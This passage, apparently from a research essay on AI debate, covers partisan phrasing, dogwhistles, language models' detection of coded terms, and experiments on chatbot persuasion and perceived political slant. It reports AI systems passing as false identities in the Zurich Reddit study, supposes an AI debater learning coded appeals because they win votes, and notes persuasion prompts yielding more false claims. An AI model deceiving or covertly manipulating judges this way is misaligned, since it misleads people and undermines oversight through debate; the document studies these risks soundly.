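| "climate change" | 23 | 94 | 4.1 for a Democrat |
| "public health" | 24 | 83 | 3.5 for a Democrat |
| "taxpayer dollars" | 47 | 19 | 2.5 for a Republican |
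| "mental health" | 59 | 32 | 1.8 for a Republican |
| "American people" | 327 | 205 | 1.6 for a Republican |

Even "climate change" makes up less than one in a thousand of the Democrats' phrases, so most one-minute speeches don't contain it. This is why a minute of speech reveals less about the speaker's party than a single telling phrase can. The ratios also change over time. In 2007–08, "American people" was slightly more common among Democrats.

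Most of these phrases have an ordinary use. A debater who argues that licensing AI models would protect public health may mean only that, but an undecided listener who used the table would become 78% confident that the debater was a Democrat.

### Ten phrases that lean the same way

Weak hints can add up. Suppose the parties use a phrase in the ratio 60 to 40, so that it has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Hearing it once takes an undecided listener to 60%. If a speaker uses ten such phrases, all leaning Republican and all independent, the combined ratio is

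1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58,

and the listener should be 98% confident that the speaker is a Republican.

A real Republican would rarely choose their own party's phrase every time. Given ten choices between a Republican phrase and a Democratic one, each at 60 to 40, they would choose the Republican phrase six times on average. The combined likelihood ratio would then be only 1.5², or 2.25, so a listener who started at even odds would be 69% confident that the speaker was Republican. The chance of a Republican choosing their party's phrase all ten times is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. An AI debater trained to sound Republican could do it every time, so a perfectly consistent vocabulary might be a sign of imitation.

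Real phrases also aren't independent evidence. Someone who has said "death tax" once will probably say it again, and people discussing taxes use several tax phrases together. Parties also coordinate their language. Gentzkow and colleagues mention a Republican "Theme Team" set up in the early 1990s to develop phrases for the whole party, and a 2006 memo in which Luntz advised candidates on how to talk about taxes, budgets and trade. If the ten phrases always occur in five pairs, their combined ratio is 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and the listener should be 88% confident. If every speaker who uses one of them has copied all ten from the same memo, hearing all ten gives the listener no more evidence than hearing one.

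Gentzkow and colleagues acknowledge that leaving these connections out of their model is restrictive. Their figure of 0.73 for a one-minute speech may therefore be too high, although their preferred estimation method tends to underestimate.

A speaker's vocabulary is a better guide to their party than to their views. Gentzkow and colleagues found a correlation of 0.54 between how Republican a member of Congress sounded and how conservatively they voted, but it fell to 0.13 when they controlled for party. A judge who notices "death tax" can tell which party the speaker probably belongs to, but very little about whether the speaker is a moderate.

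### Wording that only some listeners notice

Anyone who follows American politics can hear the slant in "death tax", but coded language is harder to notice. In his 2003 State of the Union address, George W. Bush spoke of the "wonder-working power" in the goodness, idealism and faith of Americans. Most people heard a patriotic platitude, but many fundamentalist Christians recognised a phrase they use for the power of Christ.

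Political writers call coded phrases dogwhistles. In *Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation, and Philosophy of Language* (2018), the philosopher Jennifer Saul classifies them by whether the target audience notices the message and whether the speaker intends it. An overt dogwhistle is one that its targets understand and everyone else misses. A covert dogwhistle influences people without their realising it.

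| | Intentional | Unintentional |
|---|---|---|
| **Overt** | Bush signals his faith with "wonder-working power" | A politician copies a rival's phrase without knowing that it is code |
| **Covert** | A 1988 campaign advertisement shows a Black convict's photograph without mentioning race | Reporters replay the advertisement in stories about negative campaigning |

The convict was Willie Horton, who had attacked a couple while on leave from prison in Massachusetts. The advertisement supported George H. W. Bush against Michael Dukakis, the state's governor. Saul argues that it led white voters to draw on their existing racial attitudes when choosing a president. Reporters kept replaying it, so far more people saw it than the campaign had reached.

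An AI debater could use coded language unintentionally. It could learn a phrase because the phrase wins votes, even if nobody who trained the system knew what it signalled.

*A Simple Theory of Overt and Covert Dogwhistles*, a 2023 reply to Saul, accepts her distinction but rejects her explanation of it. The linguists Robert Henderson and Elin McCready instead classify dogwhistles by what the listener learns. McCready (2020), in *Dogwhistles, Trust and Ideology*, calls the first type "identifying" because the phrase, such as "wonder-working power", reveals only who the speaker is. The second type is "enriching" because recognising the speaker's identity also changes what the sentence means. When Representative Paul Ryan complained in 2014 about men not working in "our inner cities", some listeners took him to mean Black neighbourhoods.

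In McCready's model, listeners use Bayes' rule to work out the speaker's persona, the identity they are presenting:

P(persona | phrase) ∝ P(persona) × P(phrase | persona).

Listeners may agree on the first term on the right, which is how likely the persona was to begin with, but they differ on the second because only some of them know who uses the phrase.

Suppose a candidate uses a phrase in a speech to ten evangelicals, who would like an evangelical candidate, and ten other people, who would dislike one. Everyone starts out 50% sure that the candidate is an evangelical. The first ten know that evangelicals use the phrase nine times as often as others do, so hearing it makes them 90% sure. The other ten think anyone is equally likely to say it, so they stay at 50%. The candidate gains support from the first group without losing any from the second. If the candidate announced their faith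 openly, all twenty people would be certain, and the gains and losses would cancel out.

A speaker with only one listener has no one else to hide a coded message from, and McCready notes that a dogwhistle then works like any other social signal. A debater facing a single judge would therefore gain from coded language only if someone else might object, such as the opponent or a reviewer enforcing a ban on identity appeals.

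Listeners can also detect a signal that the speaker didn't mean to send. McCready gives the example of Jill Stein, the Green Party's presidential candidate in 2016, who criticised agencies "tied to big pharma". Vaccine opponents often use that phrase, so people accused her of opposing vaccines, although she said she thought they worked.

Henderson and McCready, in *Signaling without Saying*, treat this kind of information as social meaning, like what people learn about a speaker from their accent. It is separate from a phrase's dictionary meaning, since someone can know what "welfare" means without knowing its racial associations. But it depends on the particular phrase, because "inner city" sends a signal that "downtown neighbourhoods" doesn't. A debater could therefore make the same argument with or without the signal by changing a few words.

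### How well language models recognise the code

*From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) compiled a glossary of 340 dogwhistles, or coded terms, mostly American, and tested whether GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, could identify their hidden meanings. The researchers gave it each term in 12 differently worded prompts. When the prompt neither defined "dogwhistle" nor hinted that the term had a secret meaning, GPT-3 gave the hidden meaning in 8.5% of its answers. With both the definition and the hint, it did so in 54.3%.

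GPT-3 did better on terms that politicians use (56.0%) than on internet slang (29.4%). The gap was wider when Mendelsohn and colleagues asked it to list dogwhistles. It produced 69.4% of the political terms in the glossary but only 12.9% of the internet ones. A model that can list coded terms when asked could presumably also use them in a debate.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. They also came from an easier task than reading a debate, because Mendelsohn and colleagues pointed out the term. In a small follow-up, they gave GPT-4 whole messages and asked it to find the dogwhistle, though they still told it that each message contained one. GPT-4 correctly explained "cosmopolitan elite", which some speakers use as code for Jewish people, and "inner city", but it made mistakes on the three internet examples.

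A system checking debates for coded language would have to decide whether a term was being used as code, because most coded terms also have innocent uses. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024) gives the example of "soy", which is usually a food but can also be an insult implying that liberals are weak. The paper presents a large collection of real examples for training models to tell coded uses from innocent ones. *IYKYK* (2025) extended the research to the private vocabulary of extremist groups.

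*"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, on Chinese online reviews, where customers may disguise a complaint. Gemini caught the most coded reviews but raised more false alarms, while DeepSeek had the best balance between missed reviews and false alarms.

In *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026), researchers gave more capable models a list of the ways people encode meaning indirectly, then asked them to classify documents and mark the coded passages. GPT-5.4 classified 84.3% of the documents correctly, compared with less than 68.4% for older methods that didn't use large language models. Marking the passages was harder. Even with approximate matches counted as correct, GPT-5.4 found 62% of the coded passages, Sonnet 4.6 found 66% and DeepSeek V4 found 59%.

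None of these newer tests covers American partisan vocabulary, but I expect current models to do better on it. People have written a great deal about "death tax", and even GPT-3 did best on terms from mainstream politics. New terms are likely to be harder. *The utility of (political) dogwhistles* describes a life cycle in which a term's usefulness depends on reaching the intended audience, escaping everyone else's notice and remaining deniable. Mendelsohn and colleagues found a similar pattern in congressional speeches. In 1988, the members who mentioned Willie Horton were extremely conservative. After critics called the advertisement about him racist, the members who mentioned him were soon more liberal on average, and his name stopped working as code.

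### Whether the wording persuades anyone

Gentzkow and colleagues did not measure how partisan language affects listeners. They point out that politicians pay consultants to choose their words, which would make sense only if the words had an effect, though campaigns may also pay for things that don't work.

The best evidence that a single term can change opinions comes from the Associated Press (AP) news agency's ban on "illegal immigrant" in the articles it supplies to media outlets across the United States. Djourelova (2023), in *Persuasion through Slanted Language*, compared outlets that relied heavily on AP's articles with those that relied on them less, before and after the ban. The term became less common in the outlets that relied heavily on AP, and their audiences became less supportive of restrictive immigration policies. Those audiences' opinions on other issues didn't change.

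Party identity probably doesn't explain this result. The articles came from a news agency rather than a politician, and the effect was larger among moderates, who have less reason to follow either party. If readers had treated the term as a Republican cue, removing it should also have moved Republicans and Democrats in opposite directions. The term seems more likely to have made immigration itself look worse. But Djourelova did not assign the wording at random, so the conclusion depends on the assumption that the two sets of audiences' views would otherwise have followed similar trends.

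Coded religious language seems to work differently. The political scientist Bethany Albertson (2015) compared open religious appeals, coded ones and similar messages with no religious content. Both kinds of religious appeal persuaded people who shared the speaker's faith. Among everyone else, the open appeal failed, while the coded one did as well as the message without religion. McCready's model predicts this pattern, which suggests that the code persuades only people who recognise it.

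Recognition may have the opposite effect on covert racial language. In an experiment Saul describes, Jon Hurwitz and Mark Peffley (2005) asked people whether they would rather spend money on antipoverty programmes or on prisons for "violent criminals". For a randomly chosen group, they changed this to "violent inner city criminals". People's racial attitudes were unrelated to their answers to the original question, but adding "inner city" made racial conservatives more likely to choose prisons and racial liberals less likely. As with a party cue, averaging across the sample could hide most of the effect.

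Saul also cites Tali Mendelberg's research on the Horton advertisement, which found that racial resentment was more strongly linked to support for Bush among people who had seen more of the advertisement. The link weakened after Jesse Jackson publicly called the advertisement racist. In Mendelberg's experiments, resentment likewise influenced people's policy views after an implicitly racial advertisement but not after an explicitly racial one. An opposing debater might therefore be able to counter the effect of covert wording by pointing it out. However, Saul writes that since Donald Trump's rise she is no longer convinced that a more explicit racial dogwhistle would fail.

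She is less cautious about an experiment by Nicholas Valentino and colleagues (2002), which she takes to show that "government spending" has become a racial code. Racial resentment influenced people's choice of candidate more after they saw an advertisement about wasteful spending, even one with neutral pictures. But the comparison group saw an advertisement with no political content, while the spending advertisement named Bush and criticised Democrats. Those party cues could have produced some of the effect.

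None of these experiments shows how much of a partisan phrase's influence comes from revealing the speaker's party. To find out, an experimenter could give judges the same argument with either "estate tax" or "death tax", and tell only half of them the speaker's party. If the choice of name affected only the judges who hadn't been told, it would be working as a party cue, but if it affected both groups equally, it would be changing how they saw the tax.

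## Whether identity appeals add to information in experiments with language models

An AI debater belongs to no group, but it can produce facts faster than a person can check them. Experiments in which language models try to change people's political opinions suggest that facts usually persuade people more than appeals to identity do. In the largest experiment, telling a model to supply information made it more persuasive, while telling it to appeal to the listener's community made no measurable difference on average.

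However, these experiments compared whole styles of conversation, and in most of them the model had no opponent. They don't show how much a judge's view would change if a debater kept every argument and added one sentence about a political party.

### Eight ways to persuade

Ben Tappin and David Rand, who had tested written messages against party leaders' positions, also worked on a much larger AI project, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). It included three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. In these experiments, 19 language models, the newest from spring 2025, argued for positions on 707 political issues, including the regulation of AI.

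Each person rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, chatted with a model about it, and then rated it again. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

The researchers randomly gave the model one of eight prompts. The basic prompt told it only to be as persuasive as possible. The "information" prompt told it to focus on facts and evidence, and the "norms" prompt told it to show that other people, especially similar or important ones, agreed with the position. With "moral reframing", the model tied the position to the person's own values. With "deep canvassing", it asked about the person's views and listened before it argued.

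The supplement to *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* gives the effect of each prompt compared with the basic one:

| Prompt | Difference from the basic prompt, in points |
|---|---|
| Information | +2.29 |
| Any mixture of the techniques | +1.37 |
| Debating style, modelled on speeches in Parliament | +1.26 |
| Norms | +0.04 |
| Storytelling | −0.02 |
| Moral reframing | −0.78 |
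| Deep canvassing | −1.53 |

In absolute terms, the basic prompt moved opinion by 8.34 points and the information prompt by 10.60. The norms prompt, the closest of the eight to an identity appeal, had an effect indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.854). The estimate is precise enough that an average gain or loss of more than about half a point is unlikely.

Hackenburg and colleagues also counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Prompts that produced more claims tended to persuade more, by about 0.30 points for each extra claim. The correlation was strong, at 0.76, but with only eight prompts, its 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99.

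The information prompt produced more claims, but a smaller share of them were accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this prompt, compared with 78% under the other prompts. The false claims may have been a side effect of making so many claims, because telling another model to invent evidence did not make it more persuasive. In a debate, an opponent could attack the false claims, which might reduce the advantage of a debater who relies on quantity.

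### What the norms prompt tested

The norms prompt combined several kinds of appeal but didn't mention political parties. It told the model to "begin by establishing shared community membership", which is an identity signal. It also told the model to include endorsements from respected community figures, statistics on local support, and signs that the position was gaining ground.

A lack of claims can't explain the norms prompt's poor result. In every experiment, it produced more claims than the basic prompt, though fewer than the information prompt. The table lists the first experiment's two conversations separately.

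| Conversation | Claims: basic | Claims: norms | Claims: information | Norms effect, compared with basic | Information effect, compared with basic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, first conversation | 2.4 | 4.1 | 8.9 | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| First experiment, second conversation | 1.6 | 3.3 | 8.0 | +0.2 | +2.7 |
| Second experiment | 3.4 | 6.1 | 9.1 | +0.3 | +2.1 |
| Third experiment | 4.3 | 12.0 | 21.8 | −0.9 | +2.8 |

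In the third experiment, the norms prompt added nearly eight claims to the average conversation. At 0.30 points each, those claims should have increased the prompt's effect by about 2.3 points, but it persuaded people 0.9 points less than the basic prompt did.

One explanation is that claims about how many people support a policy persuade less than claims about what it does. Another is that the extra claims helped as usual, but the appeal to community put people off. The experiments can't separate the two, because a single prompt changed both.

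It was also hard for the models to make a convincing identity appeal. The consent form had told participants that they might talk to an AI model, so they had reason to doubt one that claimed to belong to their community. In many conversations, the model knew little about them. A debater who tells a Republican judge that Republican senators support a bill doesn't face either problem.

Giving the models personal data made them only slightly more persuasive. In the second and third experiments, some models were given the person's age, gender, education, ideology and party, along with their starting opinion. Across all three experiments, personalisation added an average of 0.43 points to an effect of about 8.5, and no version added more than 1 point. A model told that someone supported Labour could have cited Labour politicians, but the prompt only asked it to tailor its replies. The small gain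 from giving models a person's party therefore doesn't measure how much citing that party would add.

The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, a language model wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. For the open-source models, this added 2.32 points of persuasion and 1.15 claims per conversation. At the usual rate of persuasion per claim, the extra claims would account for only about 0.35 points. Most of the gain probably came from something else in the chosen replies, but we can't tell from a count of claims whether that included identity signals.

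### Facts against human experts

People can share an audience's identity in ways that a language model can't, so comparing how well the two persuade might show how much a real shared identity adds to persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations.

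The AI systems persuaded people more reliably than the experts did, even when the experts chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000. The AI systems kept their advantage when the experts had a coaching tool that let them practise against the system that had beaten them. In a separate test, AI had more than three times as large an effect on real donations to Save the Children as canvassers from a fundraising firm did.

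Hackenburg and colleagues trace the AI's advantage to the quantity of information. After coaching, the experts could tie with an AI system limited to human reply speed and message length. This fits the earlier result on claims, but the limits also left the AI less room for everything else, including sympathy, stories and appeals to identity. The contest also took place in text, where an expert's accent, appearance and reputation count for less than they would in person.

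A prompt that asks for information does not make every model more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested four models with either a plain instruction to persuade or the information prompt that Hackenburg and colleagues had used. The models argued either for letting illegal immigrants pay lower in-state college fees or against a $15 minimum wage. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of people who took the models' side.

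| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |

The three increases are small enough to be due to chance, but GPT-4.1's 4.4-point fall probably isn't. After a second experiment with newer models, Chen, Kalla and Le conclude that the information prompt helps Claude and Grok but substantially weakens GPT.

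I suspect that recent models already supply plenty of facts when told to persuade, so a prompt that demands more facts adds less and may make the conversation tedious. If so, the result is consistent with information being important, but a prompt's name is a poor guide to what a model said. The same caution applies to the norms prompt.

### Opinions and petitions

Appeals to identity may influence people's actions more than their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask people in the United Kingdom to sign real petitions on subjects such as electoral reform, facial recognition and child poverty. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website.

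In the second of two experiments, with 9,950 participants, talking to a model raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The researchers compared eight strategies. One was "identity labelling", in which the model encouraged people to see themselves as the kind of person who acts on their values. Others included making a concrete plan, promising in small steps and imagining later regret.

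Information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing people's opinions but the worst for collecting signatures, at 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies did best for signatures, at 23.7, followed by planning at 21.2 and promising at 20.6, so identity labelling must have fallen between 16.2 and 20.6. The differences between strategies were small compared with the effect of having the conversation.

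The finding is a reason not to assume that information always works better than identity appeals, but it is only loosely related to debate. Identity labelling tells people something flattering about themselves and doesn't claim that the speaker belongs to their group or that their party agrees.

Giving a verdict is also more like stating an opinion than signing a petition. Many people agree with a petition but never sign it, and most of the extra signatures the conversations produced came from people who already supported the cause. A judge has to choose a winner and loses nothing by voting, so a judge who agrees with a debater will usually vote for them. The experiments on opinion are therefore the better guide, unless the judge stands to lose something personally by the decision.

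### Personal data and invented identities

*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Francesco Salvi and colleagues, 2024) first reported the best-known experiment supporting personalisation. Each participant debated either another person or GPT-4, and some opponents received personal information about the participant. The 2025 version, cited in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), had 900 participants. GPT-4 with personal data had 81.2% higher odds of persuading someone than a human opponent without it.

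An 81.2% increase turns even odds into odds of 1.812 to 1, or a probability of 64.4%. Accounts of the experiment often give this as the success rate. It describes how often GPT-4 beat a human opponent, not the share of people who changed their minds.

The comparison also changes two things at once, since GPT-4 had the data and the human opponent didn't. To measure what the data added, a researcher has to compare the same model with and without it. Hackenburg and colleagues did this in 2025 and found the gain of 0.43 points.

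Dalmiere and colleagues' own experiment found less support for personalisation. They showed 835 Americans either neutral texts or arguments that a model had tailored to their profiles, on ten issues where Salvi's participants had changed their minds most. GPT-4's tailored arguments moved opinion no more than the neutral texts did. However, the readers couldn't reply, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

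Besides using a judge's identity, a debater could invent one of its own. In April 2025, the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite arguments against their own opinions, revealed that researchers at the University of Zurich had secretly posted AI-written comments there for months. Some of the accounts claimed false identities, including a rape survivor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

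The researchers had not asked the forum's users for consent, including those who replied to what they took for painful personal histories. The forum's rules also required anyone posting AI-written comments to say so. After the protests, the researchers decided not to publish their findings, so the results never went through peer review.

Even without these failures, the experiment couldn't have shown how much a false identity helps. The researchers didn't randomly assign false identities to comments, so the comments that had them may also have differed from the rest in subject and argument. The experiment does show that language models can pass as members of a group in a real political argument, and that people will keep talking with them.

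Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) found no persuasive benefit from having a chatbot claim to be human. In their controlled experiment, reported in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for lower college fees for illegal immigrants and identified itself as a human in a random half of the conversations. People who talked to either version became more supportive than a group that saw an unrelated video, by 0.363 points on a five-point scale. The difference between the two versions was 0.00, and any advantage from posing as a human was probably less than a fifth of the total effect.

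Being human is a very weak form of shared identity, because American voters share it with almost everyone they argue with. A chatbot that claimed to be an immigrant's teacher, or a Republican who had changed their mind, might have been more persuasive.

### Mixed sources and opposing partisans

One small result suggests that signals from both sides can help. Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, asked 1,265 people to rate political statements that were either true or false. Everyone then saw three short responses. For the control group, all three came from other participants. For the rest, one came from a bot that had the correct answer and drew on news outlets from the left, right and centre.

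People who saw the bot's response moved 0.35 points towards the truth on a five-point scale, compared with 0.10 in the control group. The shift was larger when the response included cues from sources with a mix of political leanings.

This finding is consistent with the value of an unlikely messenger, since agreement between a left-wing and a right-wing outlet is better evidence than agreement between two outlets on the same side. However, Proma and colleagues did not randomly assign people to see mixed sources. The bot tailored its sources to each person, so people who saw a mixture may have differed from those who didn't. Statements covered by outlets on both sides may also have been easier to settle. The finding is therefore weak evidence that mixed sources work, though it is a good reason to test them in an experiment.

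Researchers can also look for partisan influence by testing whether people resist a model that argues against their party. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which American voters discussed a policy with a language model. When the researchers told the model to argue for one side, it moved opinions by more than 10 percentage points relative to conversations without this instruction. Models without the instruction had no detectable effect.

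People changed their views less when the model argued against their own party. This may be compatible with the 2021 survey in which Tappin, Berinsky and Rand found that a leader's opposition didn't weaken a persuasive message, because the two studies made different comparisons. The survey compared similar partisans who had or hadn't just read their leader's position. Aldahoul and colleagues compared people whose party agreed with the model and people whose party didn't, and those two groups probably differed in more than party. A Democrat who hears the Republican case may already know several replies to it, or may disagree with it for reasons unrelated to party.

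People may also resist because they think the model is biased. Researchers can test this by telling users about a model's supposed leaning.

### Keeping the argument fixed

A model that uses half a conversation to describe what the neighbours think has less room to explain the policy, which can hide the effect of the identity appeal. Suppose, as an invented example, that each claim moves a judge by 0.3 points, and that an identity appeal moves the judge by 1 point but takes up as much space as four claims. Replacing four claims with the appeal would then move the judge 0.2 points less in total, even though the appeal itself is persuasive.

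| What the debater uses | Effect on the judge, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten claims | 3.0 |
| Six claims and an identity appeal | 2.8 |
| Ten claims and an identity appeal | 4.0 |

Adding the appeal to all ten claims would increase the debater's effect by a third. But an experimenter who compared the ten claims alone with the shorter list plus the appeal would conclude that the appeal slightly reduces the effect.

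The relevant comparison depends on the cue's length. A debater with a strict word limit would be worse off replacing four claims with a long appeal to community. But "Senate Republicans support this" takes only four words, and saying "death tax" instead of "estate tax" takes no extra space. The experiments with prompts tested something closer to the long appeal, so they are least informative about the cues that take up the least space.

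To measure what a cue adds, researchers could use a factorial experiment, which varies several features independently and tests every combination. They would first have two models debate the licensing bill and save the transcript. Then they would make versions that differ in only four ways:

- The party cue reports that the judge's party supports the bill, reports that it opposes the bill, or is absent.
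- The identity signal suggests that one debater belongs to the judge's group, suggests that it belongs to a rival group, or is absent.
- The debaters' arguments appear in full or in a short summary.
- The opposing debater's statements stay in or come out, which turns the debate into a consultancy.

Together these make 3 × 3 × 2 × 2, or 36, versions. Where a cue is absent, a neutral sentence of the same length should take its place, so that all versions are equally long. Another version could replace one argument with a cue, to test whether a debater with limited space would gain from the swap.

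The most important result would be whether full arguments weaken the cue. If each term is the share of judges who vote for the licence, researchers would calculate

(full arguments with cue − full arguments alone) − (summary with cue − summary alone).

A result of zero would mean the cue affects a judge who has read the whole debate as much as one who has read only a summary. A negative result, for a cue that favours the licence, would mean reading the full arguments weakens the cue's effect. Tappin and McKay made a similar comparison with factual descriptions of policies, but their participants didn't judge a debate. The researchers should also include closely balanced debates, where a cue is most likely to decide the verdict.

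The researchers would have to check that judges noticed the signals, which they could do by asking after the verdict which party each debater seemed to support. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* measured the perceived partisanship of a message's author in a similar way. If judges can't tell which party a debater is meant to support, a null result can't show how much identity affects their verdicts.

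An experiment can use false identities without repeating the failure in Zurich if judges agree beforehand to read statements that may be untrue, including statements about who is speaking, and learn afterwards which ones were false. The warning might make judges more suspicious than ordinary readers, so the experiment could underestimate the effect of a lie told without warning.

The main obstacle is the number of judges needed. If verdicts divide about evenly, an experiment needs roughly 3,100 judges for an 80% chance of detecting a cue that moves the verdict by 5 percentage points. Detecting a 5-point difference between the cue's effects with full and summarised arguments takes about 12,500 judges. Detecting a 2.5-point difference, which would still mean that the full arguments had halved the cue's effect, takes about 50,000. Hackenburg and colleagues have shown that researchers can recruit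 that many people. Asking each person to judge several debates would reduce the number needed, though someone who reads a party label in every transcript may guess what the experiment is about.

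## How a model's perceived political slant changes its influence

People find a language model less persuasive after a warning that it leans against their party. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), DiGiuseppe and Robison found that a short warning of this kind reduced ChatGPT's effect on people's beliefs by more than a quarter. The reduction depended on the model's perceived slant, the political leaning that users believe it has, regardless of its measured leaning.

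Both debaters may run on the same model, so a judge who distrusts that model has reason to distrust both. The effect on the verdict depends on whether the judge distrusts them equally.

### A warning before the conversation

Robison had already shown that claims about lobbyists and donors make people follow their party less. For the new experiment, DiGiuseppe and Robison recruited 2,144 Americans who believed at least one of six claims that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 4, then had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT. The researchers instructed the model, GPT-4.1, to argue for the economists' view without inventing evidence.

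Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw a blank screen. Another quarter read that AI systems can be biased despite their developers' efforts, with no mention of a direction. The third group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party's sources.

The last group read the same warning along with true facts about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Republicans learned that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden. Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. Participants from each party also saw a photograph of him with a leading politician from the other.

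| Warning | Average fall in belief, in points | Persuasion lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – |
| Training data favours the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, with facts about Altman | 0.86 | 28% |

The 95% interval for the strong warning's effect is 16% to 40%. The warning also reduced the share of people who gave up the misconception entirely, from 34.4% to 22.1%. The general warning about bias made almost no difference, so people seem to have reacted to the idea that ChatGPT was against their side rather than that it was imperfect.

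Democrats and Republicans responded about equally, and strong partisans responded no more than weak ones. People who had read the strong warning wrote more and argued more, but they showed little sign of simply dismissing what ChatGPT told them. DiGiuseppe and Robison think this fits a motive to defend one's party, though someone who honestly expected a one-sided case might also ask harder questions.

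The warnings still reduced persuasion when DiGiuseppe and Robison took account of whether a person's misconception matched their party. A mismatch should make the model more credible if its argument goes against its perceived slant, as when a ChatGPT thought to lean left argues against rent control to a Republican who supports it. People may have treated the slant as a reason for general distrust, without considering whether the model's argument went against that slant. This evidence is only suggestive, because many people may not know which party holds which view of, say, trade deficits.

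None of the experiment's participants read that ChatGPT was on their side, so the results can't show whether such a claim would make the model more persuasive. Two other experiments suggest that any gain may be small.

In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) gave 1,983 Americans a chatbot that presented itself as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. People did not measurably change their position even when a chatbot from their own party disagreed with them, but they felt less warmly towards that party. This was a hard test of persuasion because participants had picked issues they cared about, and the study was mainly about hostility between the parties.

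*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) had 705 Americans check news headlines with chatbots that leaned left or right. When a bot correctly confirmed a true headline, people's trust in it rose by about 1 point on a five-point scale. In the experiment that gave everyone both bots in turn, trust rose only negligibly more with the bot that matched the person's politics. For false headlines, the bot's perceived politics made no detectable difference.

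### Where people get their idea of a model's slant

Most people in DiGiuseppe and Robison's control group had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's politics, but a judge could form one just by reading what a model writes. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) asked more than 10,000 Americans to rate the political slant of answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that users saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the questions. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in all eight companies' models and Democrats saw one in seven companies' models, though Republicans thought the slant was stronger.

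In Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), the raters didn't know which model had written an answer, so they can't have been reacting to a company's reputation. Hiding model names from a debate's judge would therefore not hide the models' slant.

Users saw much more political slant in some models than in others. Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* reports that users thought OpenAI's o3 favoured the Democrats on 27 of 30 topics and neither party on three. They thought an early version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured the Democrats on six topics, the Republicans on three and neither on 21.

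Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also told the models to be neutral. The new answers used more words such as "balance" and "complex", and users found them better and less biased. The perceived slant fell most among Republicans, who also became modestly more interested in using the models. Hall cautions that an answer people find neutral may still be wrong. The study also did not measure whether neutral answers change more minds, and an answer that takes no side may change fewer.

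A debater can't follow this advice anyway, because it has to argue for one side. But a whole debate resembles the balanced answers that Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. Those answers gave each side a short paragraph, and people on opposite sides of an issue approved of them almost equally, with an average difference of less than 5%. The comparison is imperfect because a debate ends with a winner, whereas the balanced answers ended by acknowledging reasonable disagreement.

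Stray and colleagues also tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Liberals still approved of the ordinary answers more than conservatives did, except for those from xAI's Grok. A later version of Grok looked less neutral in a Washington Post test. It offered only left-leaning arguments in 40% of its answers, compared with 80% for GPT-5.5 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. The two tests used different questions and measured different things, but a judge's impression of Grok could depend on which one they had read about.

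Politicians and campaigners also supply cues. In July 2025, Trump issued an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which required government contractors to supply ideologically neutral models. Hall complains in *AI's Political Architecture* that the administration's effort offered no guidance on how to define or measure ideological bias. In December, Reuters reported that the government would make companies measure their models' political bias before selling to it. Early in 2026, some left-wing organisers began urging people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions in a campaign called QuitGPT. DiGiuseppe and Robison connect the campaign to political donations by AI companies and their executives.

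A Republican can hear that ChatGPT is "woke" while a Democrat hears that its makers fund Trump. An ordinary party endorsement tends to attract one party and repel the other, but accusations like these could make both parties distrust the same model. Developers' own tests of neutrality may not reassure someone who already distrusts the developer.

### Slant without a warning

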